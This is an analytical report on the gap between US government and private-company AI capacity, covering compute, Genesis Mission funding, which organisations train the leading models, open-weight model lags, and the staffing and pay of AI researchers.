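Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to a change in how the largest machines were used. In 2019 these machines, such as Summit and Sierra, were general tools for science. In the early 2020s companies began to train models they could sell, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot. Investors saw the demand and put in more money, which companies used to buy more chips and train better models. Those models brought in more customers and more investment.

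Sales have grown quickly enough to sustain this. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (current revenue scaled to a full year) rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026.

Revenue has not paid for all the chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent about $6.8 billion on computing power, including $2.7 billion to serve customers and $4.1 billion to develop its models. Investors and lenders covered the difference because they expected sales to keep growing. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's own building programme, and lenders agreed to much of it before the company's revenue jumped in 2026.

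The hyperscalers started in a stronger position because search, advertising, software and online shopping brought them enormous amounts of cash, but the cost of their building programme now nearly matches it. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected in *The finances of AI* that the five companies' capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. That expenditure was $156.1 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At that pace, the five companies spend the price of El Capitan about every eight hours. Some of the money goes to things unrelated to AI, including Amazon's warehouses, but the gap would still be large if only half of it went to AI.

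Governments usually build a few supercomputers at a time for research, from budgets that have grown slowly. These machines don't bring in revenue from customers that could fund the next one. Summit cost $200 million, Frontier cost $600 million, and El Capitan, which came later, cost about the same as Frontier. The US government has since planned larger AI machines with private partners, but by March 2025 it had spent no more than about $600 million on any one machine, while xAI's Colossus had cost $7 billion.

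A large government can easily afford $7 billion, so a shortage of money can't fully explain the gap. Until recently, governments had no comparable use for so many chips. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs chips to answer them all day, unlike a laboratory with a few thousand scientists. But serving customers accounts for only part of the gap, since the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research and training in 2025 equaled about 20 El Capitans.

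## What the United States government builds and spends

The Department of Energy probably owns more AI computing power than any other US agency, not counting whatever the defence and intelligence agencies keep secret. In November 2026 its national laboratories had three of the four fastest machines on the Top500 list, though a high rank there means little for AI. The three were El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore in California, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne in Illinois. The fastest machine was LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

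### The national laboratories' machines

The table lists the department's main AI machines in late 2026, with approximate chip counts.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Status | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 44,000 AMD MI300A | Running | Nuclear weapons scientists |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 38,000 AMD MI250X | Running | Scientists who win time in competitions |
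| Aurora | Argonne | 64,000 Intel Max | Running | Scientists who win time in competitions |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 10,000 AMD MI355X | Running | Government scientists and partner companies |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced for 2026 | Government scientists and their partners |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced, no firm date | Government scientists and partner companies |
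| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Ordered, delivery due in 2028 | Scientists who win time in competitions |

University and company scientists can compete for time on Frontier and Aurora. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, and much of that work is secret, so outside researchers have little chance of using it.

The department bought El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, but companies have a larger role in some of the newer machines. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the department's AI projects, lists Lux and Solstice as Oracle cloud machines. When the department announced them in October 2025, it described a partnership in which companies would supply equipment and capital, the laboratories would house the machines, and both sides would share the computing time. If Oracle keeps title to Solstice, anyone counting by owner will attribute the government's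 largest AI machine to a hyperscaler.

Lux entered the Top500 at number 14 and is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department, as Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reported. (Discovery is the other.) Each of its MI355X chips is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so Lux comes to about 25,000 H100e. As a share of the roughly 16 million H100e running worldwide at the end of 2025, that is:

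$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 2.5}{16{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.16\%$$

This overstates Lux's share, because Lux started up in 2026. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, about 42 million H100e would be running by the end of 2026, and Lux's share would be about 0.06%.

With 100,000 Blackwell chips, Solstice would have about 250,000 H100e, nearly six times as much as El Capitan and more than Colossus had in March 2025. It would still have only a little over half of what Amazon had at New Carlisle at the end of 2025, and about 0.6% of that 42 million.

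### A pool for academic researchers

Most universities can't afford clusters of this size. The government is trying to help them through the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on public machines or for cloud credits, models and datasets, many of which companies donate. Nvidia pledged $30 million at the start and Microsoft $20 million. A federal task force had recommended a much larger programme, costing $2.6 billion over six years.

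UIDP's *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), a briefing from an association of universities and companies, reports that the pool increasingly appears to serve only the Genesis Mission, the government's main programme for AI in science. That is one lobbyist's impression, and the NSF had told applicants only that they could seek resources from both the pool and the Mission. If it is right, academics whose work lies outside the government's chosen topics would lose an important route to AI compute, though they could still apply for time at the national laboratories.

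### How the Genesis Mission works

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a plan for the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a "closed-loop" platform for experiments. Scientists would train models on federal data, and AI agents would use them to propose and test hypotheses. Robotic laboratories would run some of the experiments, and the results would inform the next round.

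The order told the energy secretary to identify computing resources that the government and its industry partners already had. Lockwood takes this as a sign that the mission began by redirecting existing investment, since the order came with no additional funding.

The aim is to double American scientific productivity within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. It is unclear how anyone would measure this. When a Republican member asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright at a congressional hearing in June 2026 how the department would do so, Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or getting $2 trillion worth of research a year for $1 trillion, according to *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026). The speed of drug discovery can be measured, but it covers only a small part of science, and Wright gave no method for valuing research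 in dollars.

*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the department announced its first $320 million in December 2025 and that most of it went to national laboratories. Lockwood's breakdown includes $40 million for the American Science Cloud, the shared computing platform, and $30 million for a consortium that builds scientific AI models. It also includes $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running programme that pairs scientists with computing experts, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion reactor that has operated since the 1980s.

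In March 2026 the department invited proposals for another $293 million. Small teams could ask for less than $1 million for six to nine months of work, while larger teams could ask for about $5 million over several years but had to include a company. The department received more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), and chose 278 of them in July. Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The largest project will get $60 million over three years to speed up the construction of nuclear plants and make them cheaper to run.

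The department added 18 projects in October and put the first-year total at 297. Twelve of the new ones share $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). In one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer model of its experimental fusion machine. In another, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology will use AI to speed up calculations in particle physics. Together with the more than $250 million announced in July, the new awards bring the year's total to a little over $400 million, or about $1.4 million per project, which is normal for research grants but tiny next to the cost of developing a frontier model.

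The same day, the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). In July, pledges from companies and other partners had totaled just over $800 million.

Companies probably value these pledges at the prices customers pay, which would make them cheaper to provide than the totals suggest. The pledges can also take years to arrive. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) describes Microsoft's $60 million pledge as $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million of engineering and other support. Even at a steep discount, the pledges are large for this programme, since their face value is nearly six times what the department has awarded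 to the 297 projects.

### Where the $5 billion comes from

On 22 July 2026 the White House announced "more than $5 billion" in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) does not give the period the total covers or a breakdown. UIDP and AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter, collected the figures that several agencies gave for themselves. US fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to 30 September 2026.

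| Agency | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Over $1.5 billion | Over $200 million in fiscal 2026, over $1.3 billion in 2027 |
| National Institutes of Health | Over $1.2 billion | Fiscal 2026 and 2027 |
| National Science Foundation | Up to about $580 million | Not given |
| Department of Energy | Over $250 million | Up to three years for some projects |
| NASA | Over $100 million | "The next few years" |

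These add up to about $3.6 billion. The remaining $1.4 billion or so must come from other agencies or from commitments that these five did not list separately. The two largest entries cover two fiscal years and some of the others cover longer periods, so the $5 billion probably comes to at most $2.5 billion a year.

Most of the $5 billion seems to be money that agencies already had or hoped to receive and have now assigned to AI. The National Institutes of Health described its $1.2 billion as funding "aligned" with the mission's biology topics, and had already distributed some of it. More than $1.3 billion of the Defense Department's share was for a year that Congress had not yet funded. According to UIDP, Congress had appropriated only the original $300 million or so for the mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the money would come from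 the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

### The "Genesis tax"

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, argued at the June hearing that the mission imposes a "Genesis tax" on the Department of Energy's other research. As Lockwood understands it, the department took the $293 million from its research offices' budgets, gave it the Genesis name and made the same offices compete to get it back. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, also traces most of the early funding to the department's regular annual budget.

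Wright replied that the mission takes nothing from the research programmes because its AI tools apply to every field of science. This doesn't really answer Foster, because although a chemist may well benefit from a new AI tool, if the chemistry budget paid for it, some other chemistry project went without. But if most of the money goes back to the same offices for work on similar subjects, the loss to each field is smaller than the sums suggest.

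In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the Genesis Mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds. He publicly argues for more money overall. Days later, he said in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) that a shortage of funds was limiting the mission and that he had no bigger priority than Congress.

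The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 makes the denial harder to accept. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the offices under Gil would get $8.38 billion, $116 million more than in 2026. But the Energy Sciences Coalition, a group that campaigns for the department's research budget, objected to a cut of $1.261 billion to the largest of them, the Office of Science. If both figures are right, Gil's other offices would gain:

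$$\$1.261\text{ billion} + \$0.116\text{ billion} \approx \$1.38\text{ billion}$$

The $1.2 billion the administration requested for the department's new AI and quantum computing office would account for most of that gain. Some of the change may only be programmes moving between offices, because the department reorganised in late 2025. But the request also included a 54% cut to biological and environmental research. Wright defended the cut as moving money to where it would have the most effect, and gave AI-based hurricane forecasting as an example. That sounds much like the trade Foster described.

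Members of Congress made a similar complaint about the NSF at the July hearing with Kratsios, citing a *Nature* article that alleged about $1.5 billion of the foundation's funds was going to White House initiatives such as Genesis. Kratsios said the White House does not choose which proposals the NSF funds and referred questions about the totals to the foundation, which left the allegation unresolved.

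Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request, according to Wilkinson. In November, Senate appropriators proposed capping Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million. Meanwhile, a stopgap law, due to expire on 11 December, funded the department at 2026 levels.

### Training models or borrowing them

The Genesis Mission trains scientific models and relies on companies for general-purpose ones. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the laboratories would prepare decades of research data to build "a new generation" of AI models. These are meant for subjects such as materials and biology, where government laboratories have data that companies lack. For general reasoning, coding and AI agents, the Department of Energy gives its project teams "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners" (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright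 Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026).

The budget makes this division of labour almost unavoidable, because the modelling consortium received $30 million in the first round and a leading general-purpose system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. In August 2026 the department launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative, but nothing in the mission's published budget would pay for a frontier training run.

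The machines are a weaker obstacle. Colossus could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about ten weeks. On the same assumptions, El Capitan would need around 11 months, Lux about 19 months and Solstice about eight weeks. The laboratories could therefore train a model of mid-2025 size on Solstice if they used the whole machine for two months and had the data, the researchers and the compute for the many experiments that come before a final run. Scientists in other fields would presumably object to losing access for that long, and companies would have moved on to newer models by then.

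The government can use company models without any of this, and for most purposes that is the sensible choice. A fusion researcher gains little from a slightly worse general model that the government owns. But relying on company models leaves the government dependent on the companies, which decide what to train next and when to retire a model. Where access comes from pledged credits, it ends when the credits run out.

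### Federal money against company money

The Congressional Research Service puts spending on AI infrastructure by major American technology companies at about $420 billion in 2025, and cites projections of close to $600 billion in AI investment in the United States in 2026. If the government spent the entire Genesis commitment in a single year, it would amount to:

$$\frac{\$5\text{ billion}}{\$600\text{ billion}} \approx 0.8\%$$

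At the more realistic $2.5 billion a year, the share is about 0.4%. At the projected rate, companies would spend the whole $5 billion in about three days.

The government also spends on AI outside Genesis. By its own count, it spent around $3 billion a year on non-defence AI research in the mid-2020s. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Adding the $3 billion and the full $800 million to all of Genesis, assuming no overlap, gives $8.8 billion, or about 1.5% of the $600 billion. The true total is probably lower, because Genesis now includes some of the research money and agencies need not spend the full amount of the agreements. The total leaves out secret programmes and the ordinary software that agencies buy with AI built in, but spending on those would have to be enormous to change the comparison much.

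The comparison also overstates the government's position because much of the federal money pays for scientists' salaries, laboratory equipment and cleaning up old datasets, which are useful but add no computing power. Company capital expenditure buys chips, buildings and power equipment. It might be fairer to compare Genesis with a single developer's research spending. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion in 2025 on compute to develop its models, probably more than Genesis would spend on everything in a year.

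A single fundraising can now exceed the federal programmes too. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each when it went public in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The sale raised about $81 billion, 16 times the multi-year Genesis commitment and more than 170 times the Senate's proposed ceiling for the Department of Energy's part of it.

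The gap extends beyond AI. The White House science office estimates that American companies spend roughly $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and universities combined. The federal share has been falling for decades. But the government could spend far more on AI than it does. Federal spending is about $7 trillion a year, so matching the companies' $600 billion would take less than a tenth of it. Congress would have to approve the spending, and in 2026 it turned down $1.2 billion. Some members would prefer the government to acquire shares in the companies.

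## Who trains the leading models

Chips and budgets are inputs to frontier AI. Companies dominate the output, finished models, even more than they dominate compute.

Universities trained most large models until fairly recently. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studied 650 notable models and counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. University teams produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up only of company researchers produced about 81%.

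The gap was even wider for language and image models that learn from data without human labels. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. The largest such model from a university-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, but training it still took less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model.

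Besiroglu and colleagues attribute this partly to money and partly to staff. Large clusters need dedicated engineers, while doctoral students often work alone or in small teams. Many academics also see little point in making small improvements to a well-explored kind of system.

China was a partial exception. Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry. Besiroglu and colleagues singled out the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-sponsored laboratory, for its funding and compute. The academy is not among the 20 organisations listed in the most recent count of notable models.

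### The count for 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey that draws on Epoch AI's database, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (92%), companies and universities together produced five, and a university alone produced one. The remaining two are listed under "other". The report has no category for governments, so a government laboratory's model would presumably be one of those two. At least one of them probably came from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that had one notable model that year.

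Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically important or attracting many citations. When Besiroglu and colleagues used the database, a model could also qualify through wide use or deployment in a notable product. They dropped those two criteria because companies have easier access to large numbers of users. If the criteria still apply, the companies' 92% is a little too high. Stanford HAI also copied the data on 12 February 2026, before papers from late 2025 had time to collect citations, which probably counts against universities more than companies. Corrections for both problems would have to be very large to change the finding that companies train most of the leading models.

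The count also gives every release equal weight, so OpenAI's 19 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic's seven don't show which company had better models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in several sizes, and Epoch AI lists each size as a separate model.

### A tally of the top 18

A ranking by capability avoids this problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores each model in its *LLM Leaderboard* on an index of nine tests. The areas tested include office work, coding, science and factual recall, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On 30 October 2026, 18 models scored 30 or more, counting each model once at its best setting. The table groups them by developer and uses the same class definitions as the earlier table of eight holders.

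| Developer | Country | Models scoring 30 or more | Best score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | 3 | 59 | Private |
| Anthropic | United States | 4 | 58 | Private |
| OpenAI | United States | 3 | 57 | Private |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 50 | Private |
| Moonshot | China | 1 | 46 | Private |
| SpaceXAI | United States | 1 | 35 | Private |
| Alibaba | China | 1 | 34 | Private |
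| DeepSeek | China | 1 | 32 | Private |
| Z.ai | China | 1 | 32 | Private or state-backed |
| Xiaomi | China | 1 | 30 | Private |

None of the 18 models came from a state-owned company or a public body. Z.ai is the only doubtful case. It grew out of Tsinghua, a public university that Epoch AI credits as co-developer of one of Z.ai's 2025 models, and funds belonging to several Chinese city governments invested in the company that year. Counting Z.ai as state-backed would still leave 17 of the 18 models private. Counting every Chinese company as part of the state would give the state only five, the best of which scored 13 points less than Google's leading model.

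The order changed within weeks. By 23 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and new models from two other companies, Alibaba and Tencent, had entered the top 20. The order also depends on the test. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which covers office work in 44 occupations, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came third, and OpenAI, which wrote the tasks, had no model in the top 15. All 15 entries were from companies.

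### What the scores can compare

Scores on the Artificial Analysis index are comparable only within the same version of the index. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported its score as 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. A week later its score was 46 and nine models were ahead of it, presumably because Artificial Analysis had switched to a harder set of tests. The scores also aren't proportional, so a model with 60 isn't twice as capable as one with 30. The tests are mostly in English, which may be unfair to models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers.

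The Epoch Capabilities Index is better for comparisons over time. Epoch AI combines results from many tests, old and new, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, but a ten-point gap should represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale. A model needs results on at least four tests to get a score. A specialised model can score low even if it excels in its own field.

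Neither index covers every public model. Abu Dhabi's Falcon and Switzerland's Apertus, for example, had no score on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

### The best model from a public body

No government laboratory had a scored model on that November list. The best model from a state-owned company was China Mobile's JT-4.1 Flash, which came 38th with a score of 19. The best from a public university was K2 Horizon, which came 40th with 18. Its developer is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which the government of Abu Dhabi founded.

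The gap in months depends on when a private model first reached the same level. The Artificial Analysis index can't show this directly because, as Globaia notes, the new version re-scored only the newest models. However, MiniMax M3, from a private Chinese company, has scores on both versions and can link them. In November it scored 19 on the new version, level with China Mobile's model. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 44 on the older version, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released on 17 February 2026. By this comparison, China Mobile was about nine months behind on 23 November.

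The lag is longer on the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. That makes the lag 15 months. This estimate is very uncertain because Epoch AI's range for DeepSeek V4 Pro runs from 147 to 157, and private models reached those levels between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

The true figure is probably nearer 15 months than nine. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are both open-weight models, so public tests may have overstated their capabilities in June, making the nine-month figure too short. The estimate also relies on two links to connect China Mobile's model to a date, and an error in either would affect the result. About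 a year is a reasonable guess.

K2 Horizon has the advantage of being more open than nearly all its competitors. The university MBZUAI (2026) published the weights, training data and training code for all six models in the series, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code. Someone who wants to know how a model came to behave as it does can learn more from K2 Horizon than from a stronger model whose developer keeps its methods secret.

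### Running a model that someone else built

A government that wants its own strong model can download an open-weight one instead of training it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far the best of these models trail closed ones. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka used an Artificial Analysis scale designed for comparisons over time and measured each lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched the score.

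How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. It thinks even this may understate the gap, because their developers seem to tune them more aggressively for tests. The lag is longer still on cyber tasks, which matter to defence ministries.

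The best open-weight model was probably about nine months ahead of any model from a public university or a state-owned company. A ministry that wanted capability quickly would do much better to download a company's model than to train its own.

Running a frontier model for a small number of users wouldn't take many chips. *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, from IFM, a university's model-building institute, gives instructions for running one copy of its model on eight chips. Amazon's Ergo has about three times as many parameters, so a copy might need two or three times as many chips. A university cluster of 200 H100s is far too small to train a frontier model but could run several copies of Ergo. Serving a whole civil service would take far more chips.

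By Raschka's figures, an American agency that refuses to run Chinese models has to accept a lag of six months instead of three. A government that downloads a model has no right to the next one. If Moonshot and Amazon stopped publishing weights, the copies it already had would keep working but would fall further behind each month, and the government would have learned little about how to train a replacement.

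### Models that companies keep to themselves

These lags are all measured from the best public model, but companies have better unreleased ones. *Under the Radar*, a mid-2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that the leading companies' unreleased models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. The paper gives no method for this figure and argues for making companies disclose such models, so the estimate calls for some caution. But some lead is almost inevitable, because after training a model, a company spends weeks teaching it to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

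If two months is about right, the lags add up as follows. The figures are in months and describe late 2026.

| What a government uses | Behind the best public model | Behind companies' unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| The best public model, by subscription | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own chips | 3 | 5 |
| Amazon's Ergo on its own chips | 6 | 8 |
| The best model from a state-owned company or public university | 9–15 | 11–17 |

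Company staff use unreleased models for AI research, among other things, so the companies' lead may help them extend it. The institute also expects the lead over the public to grow, because companies have begun to release their strongest models in stages. Anthropic, for instance, sells the public Fable, a version of its more powerful model Mythos with reduced abilities in areas such as cyber and biology. Only selected partners can use Mythos. A government among those partners would be ahead of the first row of the table. The United States also now has a voluntary scheme for testing some models before release.

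The scheme's testing and access rules apply to models that a company plans to release, and some companies may have no such models for years. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started, has never released a model, so it is absent from the 95 notable models and the top 18, whatever it has trained.

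## Where leading AI researchers work

Most leading AI researchers work for companies, a sizeable minority work at universities, and very few work for governments. Of the people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 and took jobs in one of those sectors, 288 went to companies, 145 to universities and nine to governments. The share of the very best researchers who work for companies is harder to establish, because it depends on how "best" is defined.

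### How studies define a leading researcher

The best-known definition of a leading AI researcher uses conference papers. The Global AI Talent Tracker, built by the Paulson Institute's former think tank MacroPolo, treated researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences, as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and those whose papers earned an oral presentation as roughly the top 2%. In its 2022 sample, 42% of the larger group worked in the United States and 28% in China. For the smaller group, the figures were 57% and 12%. These headline results sort researchers by country, not by type of employer, so they don't show how many worked for companies.

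Any count of papers also misses many company researchers, because companies publish less. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally good researchers, 600 at companies and 400 at universities. If 30% of the company researchers and 80% of the academics publish at a top conference in a given year, the count includes 180 company researchers and 320 academics. Companies then seem to employ 36% of the talent when they employ 60%.

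Citations measure influence over a longer period, but they favour older researchers and older work. Someone who wrote a famous paper at a university in 2015 and has since worked on secret models will still rank highly, perhaps under the old affiliation. A young researcher who improved the training of a current model may have hardly any citations.

Lists of the people who worked on frontier models measure the relevant skill more closely, but they vary too much to compare. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people, too many to all be considered elite, while Anthropic's reports on its Claude models generally credit nobody by name.

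Doctorates are the easiest measure to count every year, and the main survey has a separate category for government. But they cover people entering the field rather than those leading it, and they leave out some of the most important researchers, such as Alec Radford, who has no doctorate but was the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers.

### Where new doctorates go

The shift of AI researchers to companies began well before ChatGPT. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Science, 2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004, compared with almost 70% in 2020. Companies were also hiring professors away from universities at about eight times the 2006 rate.

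The main source for such figures is the Taulbee Survey, in which North American computing departments report where their graduates went. Stanford HAI uses it to track where AI PhD graduates went, up to 2024. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* adds a later year, but it covers all computing fields and only degrees from US universities. The table leaves out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other work.

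| Graduates | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2010 | 76 (49%) | 72 (47%) | 6 (4%) |
| AI, 2022 | 280 (77%) | 79 (22%) | 3 (1%) |
| AI, 2024 | 288 (65%) | 145 (33%) | 9 (2%) |
| All computing, 2025 | 935 (64%) | 488 (33%) | 44 (3%) |

Universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates since 2022, companies took eight and governments six. Stanford HAI attributes all of the growth to academia, a slight overstatement, and takes this as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities.

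The second claim looks weaker now. Among 63 departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020, the share of new computing PhDs who went into industry fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025. Some graduates counted as going into academia are postdoctoral researchers on short contracts, who may well join companies a year or two later.

Governments hired six new AI PhD graduates in 2010 and nine in 2024, so Stanford HAI's statement that the number "gradually increased" is accurate only from the low point of 2021. The numbers are too small for a single year's change to mean much. Departments also didn't know where 578 of the 2,093 computing graduates of 2025 had gone, and people who join secretive agencies might be more likely than others to be among them. But even if the true number entering government were several times higher, it would still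 be far below the number entering industry.

### Government staff

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the largest government group working on frontier AI safety. It has "over 100 technical staff", according to a June 2026 advertisement for its *Chief Research Officer* post. They test companies' models, often before release, and study the risks, but they don't train frontier models.

Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. If the same staff ratio holds for technical staff, CAISSI has around 30. Its budget suggests a similar number. IFP puts the centre's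 funding at about $15 million for fiscal 2026 and the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so it could employ about 43 if it spent its whole budget on them.

It isn't growing, either. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the centre's parent agency.)

The US national laboratories employ far more scientists. The Department of Energy says about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff support the Genesis Mission. Most of them specialize in other subjects, such as physics and materials, and may use AI in their work. There seems to be no public count of how many could help train a frontier model.

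The US government has also lost technical staff since 2025. When the new administration cut federal jobs that February, it targeted employees in roughly their first year, who made up most of the staff of the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor left within months, and the centre still had no permanent director in November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would leave for the White House. They could make up nearly a tenth of the staff, although they would stay in government.

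The government can be slow to replace staff, as the cyber agency CISA shows. It lost about a third of its workforce from early 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and by May 2026 it planned to hire more than 300 people. In September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026). Few of them would be AI researchers, but AI researchers who needed clearances would have to go through a similar process.

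In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, a recruitment scheme meant to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years. Their main task is to modernise the agencies' software and help them adopt AI, so the scheme adds little to the government's capacity for frontier research.

### The pay gap

These figures come from job advertisements, official pay scales and press reports.

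| Position | Annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, Alan Turing Institute (UK) | £45,505–£51,465 | June 2026 |
| Most offers at the AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | August 2026 |
| Head of AI and emerging technology, UK science ministry | Up to £174,000 | February 2026 |
| US Tech Force member | About $150,000–$200,000 | December 2025 |
| Top of the standard US federal scale, Washington | $195,200 | 2025 |
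| AI researcher, DeepSeek (China) | Up to 1.54 million yuan (about $210,000) | Early 2025 |
| OpenAI employee, shares only, average | About $1.5 million | 2025 |

The OpenAI figure, which the Wall Street Journal reported, is an average across roughly 4,000 employees, including people who aren't researchers, and a few very large awards probably raise it a lot. Even so, it is nearly eight times the top of the federal pay scale, and it excludes cash salaries. The most sought-after people earn much more. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, or about $62 million a year, which is four times CAISSI's entire funding.

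Britain's AI Security Institute pays above the normal civil service scale by adding a "technical allowance" to base salary. An advertisement for its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* post lists £145,000 at the top level, made up of £74,605 in base salary and a £70,395 allowance. The employer's pension contribution, at 28.97% of base salary, adds about £21,600. At $1.35 to the pound, the £145,000 is almost exactly the US federal limit of $195,200. IFP thinks CAISSI will need to pay its senior researchers more than that limit, which special federal pay authorities allow.

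### What moves people

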